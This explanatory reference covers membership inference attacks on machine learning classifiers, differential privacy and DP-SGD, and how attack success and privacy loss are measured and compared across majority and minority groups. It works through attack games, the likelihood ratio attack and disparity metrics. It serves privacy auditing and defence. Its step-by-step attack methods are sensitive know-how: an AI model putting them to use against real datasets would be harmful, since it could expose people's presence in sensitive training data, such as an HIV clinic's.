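# Membership inference and the privacy losses of majority and minority groups

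## What does it mean for a group to lose privacy when a model is trained?

A trained machine learning model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data, and a membership inference attack tries to find this out. Researchers measure privacy loss by how well such attacks succeed. They can score an attack separately on men and women, or on patients with common and rare diseases, to see which groups lose the most privacy. Most studies of ordinary training find that groups with few records lose more than groups with many. The findings are less settled for training under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model.

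### Records the model has seen

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a probability for each possible label. A hospital might use one that takes a patient's age, blood values and earlier diagnoses and returns the probability of readmission within a month. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The hospital's training data are the records of past patients, each paired with the label that turned out to be correct.

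The loss measures how badly the model does on one record. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so a probability of 90% means a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 10% means a loss of about 2.3. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) describes training as a search for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training records. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that shows how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. SGD repeatedly picks a small random batch of records, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction.

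All of those steps are meant to lower the loss on the training records, and none of them uses anyone else's records. Some of the patterns the model learns also hold for new patients, but others are accidental, such as a combination of age and blood values that happened to go with a readmission, and help only on the records they came from. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) trained decision trees (classifiers built from chains of yes-or-no questions) to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The trees were right on 72.4% of their training records and 60.1% of new ones, an overfitting gap of about 12 points. Scarce data make this worse. Models trained on small hospital cohorts often have high memorization, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

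An attacker can use the difference to test whether a record was in the training data. The attacker submits a record whose label they already know, calculates the loss from the model's output, and guesses "member" if the loss is low. A black-box attacker can do this because it requires only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker can also read the parameters. A low loss doesn't prove membership by itself, because some records are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A good attack has to distinguish these records from those that have a low loss because they were in the training data.

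### Why membership alone can be sensitive

Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model only on its own patients, to predict who will miss appointments. An insurer has a customer's routine check-up results, which don't mention HIV but include the inputs the model needs. Everyone in the training data has HIV, so if an attack shows that the customer's record was in it, the insurer learns the customer's diagnosis even though the model never returns one. Hu and colleagues give the general form of this inference for a model of any disease. It also applies outside medicine. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if the training images come from a database of criminals, a successful attack exposes a criminal history.

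The insurer may also learn things from the same model that do not count as a privacy loss in this sense. If the model shows that patients who live far from the clinic miss more appointments, the insurer has learned something about a population, which applies equally to patients whose records the clinic left out. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the attack on classifiers, limits privacy loss to what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about an arbitrary person from the same population.

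Membership in the training data is not always sensitive. If the data covered every resident of a country, nobody would learn anything from finding out that one resident was included. Researchers still run membership attacks on such models, because a successful attack shows that the model has kept some trace of the individual record beyond the general pattern. A regulator might even use the result to support a suspicion that a company used personal data without a legal basis.

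### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a given record and one without it. If the resulting models are almost the same, nobody can learn much from the model about whether the record was included. Without randomness, training would produce one fixed model for each dataset, and anyone could compare the two. The training procedure therefore has to be random, and differential privacy compares the probabilities that the two runs produce a given model.

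In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by the presence of one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality has to hold both when the record is added and when it is removed. Epsilon, the privacy budget, sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ. Delta is a small allowance for failure, and Abadi and colleagues want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. The reason for this limit is that a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with a delta of about that size.

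Suppose S is the set of all models that would lead an attacker to declare a certain record a member, and the attacker declares this 5% of the time when the record is absent. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, the attacker can declare it at most 5.5% of the time when the record is present, which is hardly better than guessing. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is 13.6%. With an epsilon of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee on its own rules out almost nothing, though an actual attack may do far worse than the formula allows.

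The guarantee holds for every record, whatever else the attacker knows. Groups do not appear in it anywhere.

### DP-SGD, step by step

DP-SGD, the method Abadi and colleagues developed, limits the influence of each record at every step of training. They rejected the simpler approach of training a model in the ordinary way and adding noise to its final parameters, because nobody has a useful tight bound on how far one record can shift those parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

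1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately. Ordinary SGD needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient. The trainer fixes a maximum length C in advance. A longer gradient shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth, and one of length 0.4 passes unchanged.
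4. Sum the clipped gradients. Thanks to the clipping, adding or removing one record can now move this sum by at most C.
5. Add random noise from a normal distribution to every entry of the sum, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise scale.
6. Divide by the expected batch size L and move the parameters a step in the opposite direction.

With $\bar g_i$ for the clipped gradient of record i and η for the step size, the update is

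$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

Each step leaks a little, so the trainer also has to track how much of the privacy budget has been used. The simplest rules for adding up the leaks give a total far larger than the true one. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter procedure, the moments accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the leak at each step and converts it to an epsilon only at the end. In their example, a batch takes in 1% of the data on average, the noise scale is 4, delta is 0.00001 and training runs for 10,000 steps, so each record is used about a hundred times. The best earlier rule gives an epsilon of 9.34 for this run, while the moments accountant gives 1.26 for the same training because its proof is tighter. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes later accountants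 that build on other variants of the definition, such as Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy.

The resulting guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training method, sees the finished parameters and controls all the other records. Researchers often accept larger privacy budgets than in this example. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained their private neural networks with an epsilon of 8, a clipping length of 1 and batches of 64 records.

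### Two meanings of "privacy cost"

Clipping and noise make a model less accurate, often more so for small groups. Much of the literature on privacy and fairness is about this harm, and it has given the phrase "privacy cost" a meaning that has nothing to do with attackers. For Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, the privacy cost to group k is

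$$\pi_k = \mathrm{acc}(\theta^*; D_k) - \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{acc}(\tilde\theta; D_k)\big],$$

the model's accuracy on the group without privacy, minus its average accuracy on the group with privacy. If private training takes a group from 85% to 70%, the group's cost is 15 points. Chang and Shokri use the same two words for a change in leakage: the rise in an attacker's success on a group when the trainer forces the model to make errors at equal rates across groups. To Abadi and colleagues a privacy cost is the amount of epsilon and delta that training has used up.

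In this reference, a group's privacy loss means leakage, which is what an attacker learns about the group's records from the trained model. Loss of accuracy, the harm Esipova describes, is separate from leakage, and either can increase while the other decreases. When Suleymanov and colleagues applied differential privacy, attacks became less successful, but accuracy on some groups, often underrepresented ones, fell to near chance.

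Confusing the different senses of privacy loss can make a study appear to show something it did not test. In their review of earlier work, Esipova and colleagues write that "overrepresented groups can incur higher privacy costs", citing a study of speech by Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019), *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*. A reader thinking of leakage will take this to mean that attackers learn more about majorities, but the study did not test whether larger groups leak more. It measured privacy as an attacker's failure to guess a speaker's gender, and tried to protect it by training the model against a gender classifier, without differential privacy. The only results it breaks down by group are for how well the model recognized emotion in men and in women. On one dataset of acted speech, protection lowered the score for men from 0.65 to 0.64 and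 for women from 0.62 to 0.57, but this pattern did not recur in other datasets.

### Majority in the data, privilege in society

The word "majority" can also be misread. Here a majority or overrepresented group is the one with more records in the training data, and a minority or underrepresented group is the one with fewer. Fairness research often divides people into privileged and unprivileged groups, and people easily assume that the privileged group is also the larger one.

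ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, the one most often used to study reoffending, shows how wrong this can be. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica, a US newsroom, obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, matched them with court records and published the result. The counts below are for the commonly used set of 6,172 defendants and come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The last column shows how Suleymanov and colleagues classed each group.

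| Group | Records | Share | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 51.4% | unprivileged |
| White | 2,103 | 34.1% | privileged |
| Other | 894 | 14.5% | unprivileged |
| Men | 4,997 | 81.0% | unprivileged |
| Women | 1,175 | 19.0% | privileged |

African-American defendants are a little over half of the records, so they are the majority in the data, and both groups classed as privileged are minorities. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows earlier work in calling white defendants the majority race in a larger version of the data, although the counts in its own table add up to 3,557 white and 5,133 African-American defendants. "Overrepresented" can also describe a group whose share of the data exceeds its share of the population. This is true of African-American defendants too, since *D-BIAS* (2022) puts them at 60% of the data when only the two largest races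 are counted, compared with 17% of Florida's population.

The distinction between a privileged group and a majority group determines how to read the result of a leakage study. If an attack on a COMPAS model worked better on white defendants than on African-American ones, the group losing more privacy would be socially privileged but also a minority in the data. The result would therefore fit the usual pattern of minorities losing more privacy.

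### The puzzle

Recent work strongly supports the usual pattern, in which minority groups face the higher risk. In a study of medical AI in *Nature*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found disproportionately high attack success on underrepresented patients, whether they grouped patients by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Nature Asia's press summary links this to these patients' more distinctive data. In *SoK*, a review of work on fairness and privacy, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) also report that minority groups often face the higher risk. They add that differential privacy limits everyone's vulnerability but does not remove the differences between groups within that limit.

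Below that ceiling, the group that loses more privacy may change. Some findings suggest that the majority group loses more under private training. This seems odd, because a record from a large group has more records like it in the data and should be harder to pick out.

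## How does a contest between an attacker and a trainer define privacy?

Researchers define membership inference precisely as a game in which a trainer hides whether a record is in the training data and an attacker guesses. An attacker who wins only half the rounds has learned nothing, since a coin toss would do as well. The further the attacker's win rate rises above half, the greater the privacy loss.

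### The rules

Chang and Shokri let the attacker choose the record:

1. The attacker picks a record z and shows it to the trainer.
2. The trainer draws a dataset of n records at random from the population and tosses a fair coin in secret. On heads, the trainer overwrites a random record with z. On tails, the data stay as they are.
3. The trainer trains a model on the data and gives the attacker access to it.
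4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed, that is, whether z is a member.

A single round proves little, because a blind guess wins half the time. Over many rounds, with new tosses and new data, two rates emerge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of heads rounds in which the attacker says "member", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tails rounds in which the attacker says it. Because the coin is fair,

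$$\Pr[\text{win}] = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TPR} + \tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring leakage by the attack advantage, which is TPR − FPR. An attacker who says "member" in 60% of heads rounds and 40% of tails rounds wins 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2. An attacker who always says "member" catches every member but also flags every non-member, so the advantage is 0.

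Chang and Shokri define the individual privacy risk of z as the probability that the most powerful attacker wins. It runs from 0.5 to 1. The subgroup privacy risk is the average of the individual risks in a subgroup:

$$\mathrm{PR}(G_g^y) = \mathbb E_{z\sim \mathcal D_g^y}\big[\mathrm{PR}(z)\big].$$

Here g is a protected attribute such as sex and y is the true label, so in the COMPAS data women who reoffended are one subgroup and women who did not are another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, average over whole groups and use advantage, which is twice the chance of winning minus one. In one of Chang and Shokri's experiments, a record's measured risk rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they forced the model to make errors at equal rates across groups, so the advantage rose from 0.26 to 0.86.

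Nobody can test every possible attacker, so apart from sampling error, a measured risk is a lower bound on the risk in the definition. A group's average risk also doesn't show how the risk is spread among its members. If an attacker has an advantage of 0.9 against ten people in a group of 100 and none against the rest, the group's average is 0.09, the same as in a group where the attacker has an advantage of 0.09 against everyone.

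### Average cases and worst cases

In the game of Yeom and colleagues, the trainer tosses the coin after training. On heads the attacker receives a random record from the training data, and on tails a fresh one from the population. The attacker also knows the size of the dataset and the distribution it came from. Without the model, this knowledge gives the attacker no reason to favor either source, so any advantage comes from the model. But each round uses a new record, so the result describes the risk to a typical record and may be a poor measure of the risk to an unusual one.

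Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) define four versions of the game in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. The versions differ in what stays the same from round to round, which changes what the attacker's success measures.

| Game | Same in every round | Changes between rounds | What success measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | nothing | data, model and record | leakage of a training method about a typical record |
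| Fixed model | data and model | record | leakage of one released model about its training data |
| Fixed record | record | other data and training randomness | leakage about one person, averaged over who else is in the data |
| Fixed record and data | record and all other data | training randomness | leakage about one person in one particular dataset |

A regulator who examines a published model would want the fixed-model game. A patient deciding whether to join a study that is still recruiting would want the fixed-record game, since nobody yet knows who the other patients will be. The game with a fixed record and fixed data becomes a worst-case game if someone chooses the record and the data to make the record as exposed as possible. Auditors of private training use this version because it comes close to the guarantee of differential privacy, which also has to hold in the worst case.

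Chang and Shokri's definition fits the fixed-record game. But their measurements use one loss threshold for each subgroup, so Yang and colleagues classify the method as an average-case audit.

Averaging an attack's success over many datasets can hide the risk to a record in one particular dataset. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost in the Averages* with Synthpop, a program that generates artificial records resembling real ones. They ran it on 1,000 people from Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, and attacked every record in two ways, once with the other 999 records fixed and once with new ones each time. An attack's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a model trained with the record than to one trained without it, and they called a record high-risk if the AUC was above 0.8. Of the records that were high-risk in the fixed dataset, 94% fell below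 the threshold when the other records varied. They argue that the most exposed records tend to be outliers, and that someone who stands out among one set of 1,000 people may have close neighbors in another. If small groups contain more outliers, averaging over datasets will understate their losses the most.

The choice of game can also change a finding about groups. A true leave-one-out test needs hundreds of models for each record, so Yang and colleagues approximate it by tossing a separate coin for every record and auditing all the records with the same models. They treated the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset as groups and compared the most exposed digit with the least exposed. An average-case audit with one threshold per digit found a gap of about 1.25 percentage points of advantage with or without private training. Their record-by-record audit found a gap of 4.92 points under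 ordinary training and 3.54 under private training with DP-SGD, so only this audit showed that private training narrowed the gap.

### The limit that epsilon sets

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the advantage. Let delta be zero, and apply the guarantee to the models that make the attacker say "member". The probability of getting one of them is the TPR if z is in the data and the FPR if it is not, so

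$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Applied in the other direction, to the models that make the attacker say "non-member", the guarantee gives

$$1-\mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}).$$

Adding the two lines and writing Adv for TPR − FPR gives 1 + Adv ≤ e^ε(1 − Adv), and therefore

$$\mathrm{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad \Pr[\text{win}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

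Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved the version with a delta, which adds 2δ to the numerator of the limit on advantage. Yeom and colleagues had earlier proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which is useless once epsilon exceeds about 0.69, because the limit is then above 1. Ünsal (2024), in *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage*, compares the known limits and identifies the one derived here as the tightest. No tighter limit can hold for every private procedure. For example, a procedure that publishes only whether z is in the data, and gives the correct answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), satisfies the definition exactly, and an attacker who believes the answer wins at the maximum rate.

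| Epsilon | Limit of Yeom and colleagues on advantage | Tight limit on advantage | Highest possible attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | none | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 4 | none | 0.964 | 98.2% |
| 8 | none | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

These figures are for games in which the trainer adds or removes z. In Chang and Shokri's game, z replaces another record, which is one removal and one addition. A guarantee about adding or removing a record can therefore weaken to twice its epsilon.

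The ceiling applies to each record and therefore to the average of any group. The best attacker's advantage is never below zero, so the gap between two groups can't exceed the ceiling either. At an epsilon of 0.1, two groups can differ by at most 0.05. At an epsilon of 8, the value Suleymanov and colleagues chose, attackers could have an advantage of 0.02 against one group and 0.95 against another, and the trainer would still have met the guarantee for everyone in both. Actual attacks usually fall far short of the ceiling. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) could break private models only at values of epsilon well above those that offer real protection in theory. But at a large epsilon the guarantee gives almost no information about how the groups compare, so the difference has to be measured.

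Humphries and colleagues also showed that the ceiling can fail if members and non-members come from different populations. Suppose all the members are patients of one hospital and all the non-members are patients of other hospitals. Removing one patient's record hardly changes the model, but the other records still reflect what is typical of that hospital, and an attacker can use this to recognize the missing patient. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the factor e^ε grows to e^(nε). The researchers split the Adult data into two clusters of similar people, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. They found that such dependencies can allow perfect membership inference even against privately trained models. Attacks also tended to improve as the researchers made the training data more unbalanced by gender. Differential privacy isn't at fault here,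 but differences between populations can mislead anyone comparing groups, because an attack may appear to pick out individuals when it has only recognized the kind of people the trainer collected.

### What the attacker believed beforehand

A fair coin means that half of all candidates are members, and outside a laboratory the share is usually much smaller. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients it admitted during an epidemic, while the candidates are everybody in the city. They replace the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability p, the attacker's prior. When the attacker says "member", the probability of being right (the posterior) is

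$$\Pr[\text{member}\mid\text{"member"}] = \frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates are members (a prior of 1%) and that an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker flags 10 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged person has about a 50% chance of being a member. If a fair coin decided membership, that chance would be about 99%. The attack's advantage, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, is 0.099 in both cases.

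Jayaraman and colleagues work out a case with the same posterior and a far larger advantage. With an epsilon of 5, a false positive rate of 1% and 100 non-members for every member, the advantage can be as high as 0.98, yet a flagged person is still a member only about half the time. Their conclusion that advantage grossly overestimates the threat in such cases seems too strong, because this attacker has raised the probability from 1% to 50% for nearly every member, while the attacker with an advantage of 0.099 has done so for one member in ten. Assessing the threat requires both the posterior, which measures how sure the attacker can be about a flagged person, and the true positive rate, which measures what share of members are exposed to that degree.

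Differential privacy limits how much an attacker's belief that a record was in the training data can change, whatever the prior. When the attacker guesses "member", the odds of membership are multiplied by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (TPR/FPR). If δ is zero, this ratio is at most e^ε. A prior of 1% can therefore rise to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, 2.7% when ε is 1, and 97% when ε is 8.

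Priors can also differ between groups. Suppose one in ten residents of one ethnic group were patients at the hospital, but only one in a hundred of everyone else. The attack with the 10% and 0.1% rates would leave the attacker about 92% sure that a flagged person from the overrepresented group was a patient, but only about 50% sure for anyone else. The attack has the same advantage against both groups, and a flag multiplies the odds by 100 in each. The overrepresented group is more exposed because its members were more likely to be patients in the first place.

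### When the attacker wants an attribute

An insurer may only want to know whether a customer is likely to fall ill, not who was in the training data. In a parable from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. The finding also persuades her to join a program to stop smoking. Her premiums would have gone up even if she hadn't taken part in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. Dwork wants differential privacy to protect people like Mary from any harm beyond what follows from a study's conclusions.

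Under an older definition, Mary does lose privacy. The statistician Tore Dalenius wanted a database to reveal nothing about a person that an outsider could not learn without it. Later work, described in *Inferential or Differential* (2012), proved that useful statistical databases cannot meet this goal. European guidance on anonymization still includes a similar standard. According to *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024), the EU's Opinion 05/2014 defines inference as anything one can infer about an individual from a data release, including patterns that hold for a whole population.

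Researchers also disagree about the baseline for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and tries to fill in the rest. Yeom and colleagues compare the attacker's success on people in the training data with its success on people outside it. By this measure, an attribute advantage implies a membership advantage, and a small epsilon limits both. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compare an attacker who has the model with one who does not. Differential privacy puts no such limit on that difference. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a risk measure for synthetic data, explains that this is because the inference relies on patterns in the population, which do not depend on any one person's participation.

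Jayaraman and Evans tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records and counted how many of the 100 most confident guesses were right. An attacker with 5,000 similar records got 62% right without the model and 64% with white-box access to it, a difference within the margin of error. An attacker with only 50 similar records got 24% right without the model and 50% with it. A model is therefore most useful to an attacker who knows little about the population.

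A model usually learns the patterns of a well-represented group better because it has more examples of them. Suppose that a model predicts diabetes correctly for 85% of people in the majority and 65% in the minority, and that half of each group has the disease. An insurer who uses the model learns more about people in the majority, including those whose records the trainer never had. A membership attack on the same model might still succeed more often against the minority, because each of its few records has a more detectable effect on the model. Either group can therefore be considered more exposed, depending on which kind of inference is measured. Private training can widen the gap in what the insurer learns, since it often reduces accuracy most for small groups.

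The larger group isn't always the easier target. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, report that attribute inference can do poorly on a dataset as a whole but very well on a few vulnerable groups. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), an attack on a model trained on the Adult dataset, where most people are white, worked best on Black people, with an accuracy of 78.2%. The model's accuracy on a racial group did not consistently predict how well the attack worked on that group. An attack's raw accuracy is also hard to interpret, because some attributes are easy to guess from a group's base rate alone. Jayaraman and Evans tested several earlier attacks and found that always guessing the most common value beat three of them in three out of four settings.

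### Is that a privacy loss?

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), a group of ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography that included Dwork, argued that inferring something about a person from a general pattern does not violate their privacy. They were responding to a study that predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the earlier data, which the study presented as a sign that the protection might be inadequate. The specialists replied that the predictions came from a general relationship between surname, neighborhood and ethnicity, and that a person who moved across the country could get a different prediction. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy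 attack," they wrote. Their position also has a practical argument in its favor, because if a group's exposure comes from the model's accuracy, the trainer can reduce it only by making the model worse for that group.

Jayaraman and Evans, following the computer scientist Graham Cormode, take the opposite view. They see a privacy risk whenever a model allows a more accurate guess about someone's personal information, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. They think it is fair to call the result "science" only if the attacker already knew the population's patterns, and their test with 50 records shows how much an attacker without that knowledge can gain. Mary's case can also support their side, because her premiums would have risen even if she had refused to take part. A protection that limits only the effects of taking part doesn't help with this harm.

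The distinction between learning about a population and learning about a person is also less clear when the population is small. *Inferential or Differential* gives an example where an attacker learns from a database that women in a certain postal code have HIV. This is a statistic if thousands of women live there, but it comes close to disclosing each woman's HIV status if only three do.

The specialists have the better argument about what a training method can be responsible for, while Jayaraman and Evans have the better argument about what the affected person has lost. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) suggests a way to separate the two questions. It compares a smoker who took part in a cancer study with one who did not. An outsider can infer the non-participant's risk only from general knowledge, but an inference about the participant may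 also draw on that smoker's own data. Anyone who measures the risk should be able to say how much comes from each source. For a model, this means running the same attribute attack on people in the training data and on similar people outside it, separately for each group. Any extra success on the people in the data is due to their participation, and differential privacy can limit it. The rest of the attack's success would remain even if similar people had taken their places in the data, and only restrictions on who may use the model, and for what, would protect them from it.

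## How is an attack turned into a privacy figure for a group?

A group's measured privacy loss depends on the attack as well as the model. A weak attack misses some of the leakage, and if it misses more in one group than in another, the comparison between the groups will also be wrong.

### One loss threshold for everyone

The simplest attack guesses "member" if a record's loss is below a threshold, which is the same for every record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a classifier trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, which is an advantage of 0.2. Its "member" guesses should be most reliable for the images with the lowest losses, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were members. All of the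 1% with the highest losses were non-members. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training data, but a low loss is only weak evidence that it was.

A single threshold can also hide leakage in whole groups. Suppose nearly all losses are below 0.3 in one group and above 1 in another, for members and non-members alike. With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker guesses "member" for almost everyone in the first group and "non-member" for almost everyone in the second. The advantage is close to zero in both groups, however much the model leaks.

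### One threshold for each group

Chang and Shokri avoid this problem by giving each subgroup its own threshold. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that the best attacker who knows each record's group does at least as well overall as the best attacker who doesn't. But the improvement can be small. When Carlini and colleagues used a separate threshold for each class of image, the attack became no more accurate and found no more members at low false positive rates. A group threshold also doesn't account for some records in the group being easier or harder than others.

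### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore adapt the attack to each record. Their likelihood ratio attack estimates how the model would treat the record if it had trained on it and if it had not:

1. Draw many random datasets from the population and put the target record in half of them.
2. Train a shadow model on each dataset.
3. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to the score φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution.
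4. Fit one normal curve to the scores from the models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
5. Calculate the same score from the target model and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

In symbols,

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\varphi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2))}{p(\varphi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2))}.$$

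The attacker guesses "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

For example, models might label an easy image with about 99% confidence whether or not they trained on it, while their confidence on a hard image is typically 30% if they didn't train on it and 90% if they did. The target model gives the easy image 99% and the hard image 90%. An attacker who looks only at the loss will think the easy image is more likely to be a member. But if scores vary around their typical values with a standard deviation of 1, Λ is 1 for the easy image, so the attacker learns nothing about its membership, and about 100 for the hard one.

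If the attacker knew the exact probability of every possible model with and without the record, no attack could do better than one based on this ratio. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) applies this classical result from statistics to attacks on one fixed record. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions of models with and without the record, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. A real attack does worse because it uses only the model's confidence and estimates the curves from a limited number of shadow models.

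With 256 shadow models, the likelihood ratio attack was 63.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.4% for the single threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio attack found 8.4% of the members, while the single threshold found practically none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard the likelihood ratio attack as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates. A version that needs less computation trains all its shadow models without the target record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack.

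Suleymanov and colleagues adapted the attack to subgroups. For a subgroup g, their version is

$$\Lambda^g = \frac{p(\varphi^g_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal N(\mu^g_{\text{in}}, (\sigma^g_{\text{in}})^2))}{p(\varphi^g_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal N(\mu^g_{\text{out}}, (\sigma^g_{\text{out}})^2))},$$

where the means and variances come only from records in that subgroup. As written, this gives one pair of curves for the whole subgroup, whereas the original attack, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes it, fits a pair for each target record. If the code follows the formula, much of the attack's strength is gone. When the two curves are equally wide, ranking a subgroup's records by Λ is the same as ranking them by loss, so the attack is equivalent to one threshold per group.

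In *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025) used pairwise likelihood ratio tests to compare a target record with non-members from the same sensitive subgroup. They tested models with fairness constraints on three datasets about law students, bank customers and criminal defendants. Standard threshold attacks underestimated leakage at low false positive rates, especially for sensitive subgroups.

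### The leave-one-out attack

A leave-one-out attack tests one target record while holding all the other training records fixed. The auditor trains the model many times with the target record and many times without it, then finds the threshold that best separates the record's losses in the two cases. Only the target record and the randomness of training can change the loss, so even a small effect of the record can be detected. An outsider could hardly do this, since it requires all the other training records, but an auditor at the company that trained the model could.

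The method is expensive. With 200 trainings including the record and 200 excluding it, auditing 600 records takes 240,000 models.

### From attack results to a difference between groups

Researchers compare an attack's results across groups in several ways. *Privacy for All* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines vulnerability disparity as the attack's true positive rate on a protected group, such as women, minus its true positive rate on everyone else. *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and Their Countermeasures* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines privacy-leakage disparity as the absolute difference in attack accuracy between two subgroups with the same label, such as women and men who both earn more than $50,000. For more than two groups, Yang and colleagues subtract the lowest group advantage from the highest. Suleymanov and colleagues do the same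 with attack accuracy, which makes their gap half as large for the same results.

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% on men, and rates of 70% and 60% on women. Its accuracy is 60% on men and 55% on women, and its advantage is 0.2 on men and 0.1 on women.

| Measure | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disparity | true positive rates | 10 points, with women more exposed |
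| Privacy-leakage disparity | attack accuracies | 5 points, direction not given |
| Gap between most and least exposed groups | attack advantages | 10 points, direction not given |

Women appear more vulnerable under vulnerability disparity, even though the attack separates members from non-members better among men. The measure ignores false positives, so an attacker can raise a group's figure just by labelling more of its records as members. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues attacked differentially private models trained on COMPAS data. As the protection became stronger, the true positive rate rose sharply, but the attack also flagged more non-members, and the share of flagged records that were really members fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

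The other two measures include false positives but don't show which group is worse off, so a reader also needs each group's figure. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups tends to grow with the number of groups, even if they all have the same true risk. If each group's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected gap is about 1.1 points for two groups and 3.1 points for ten.

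### What the overfitting gap proves

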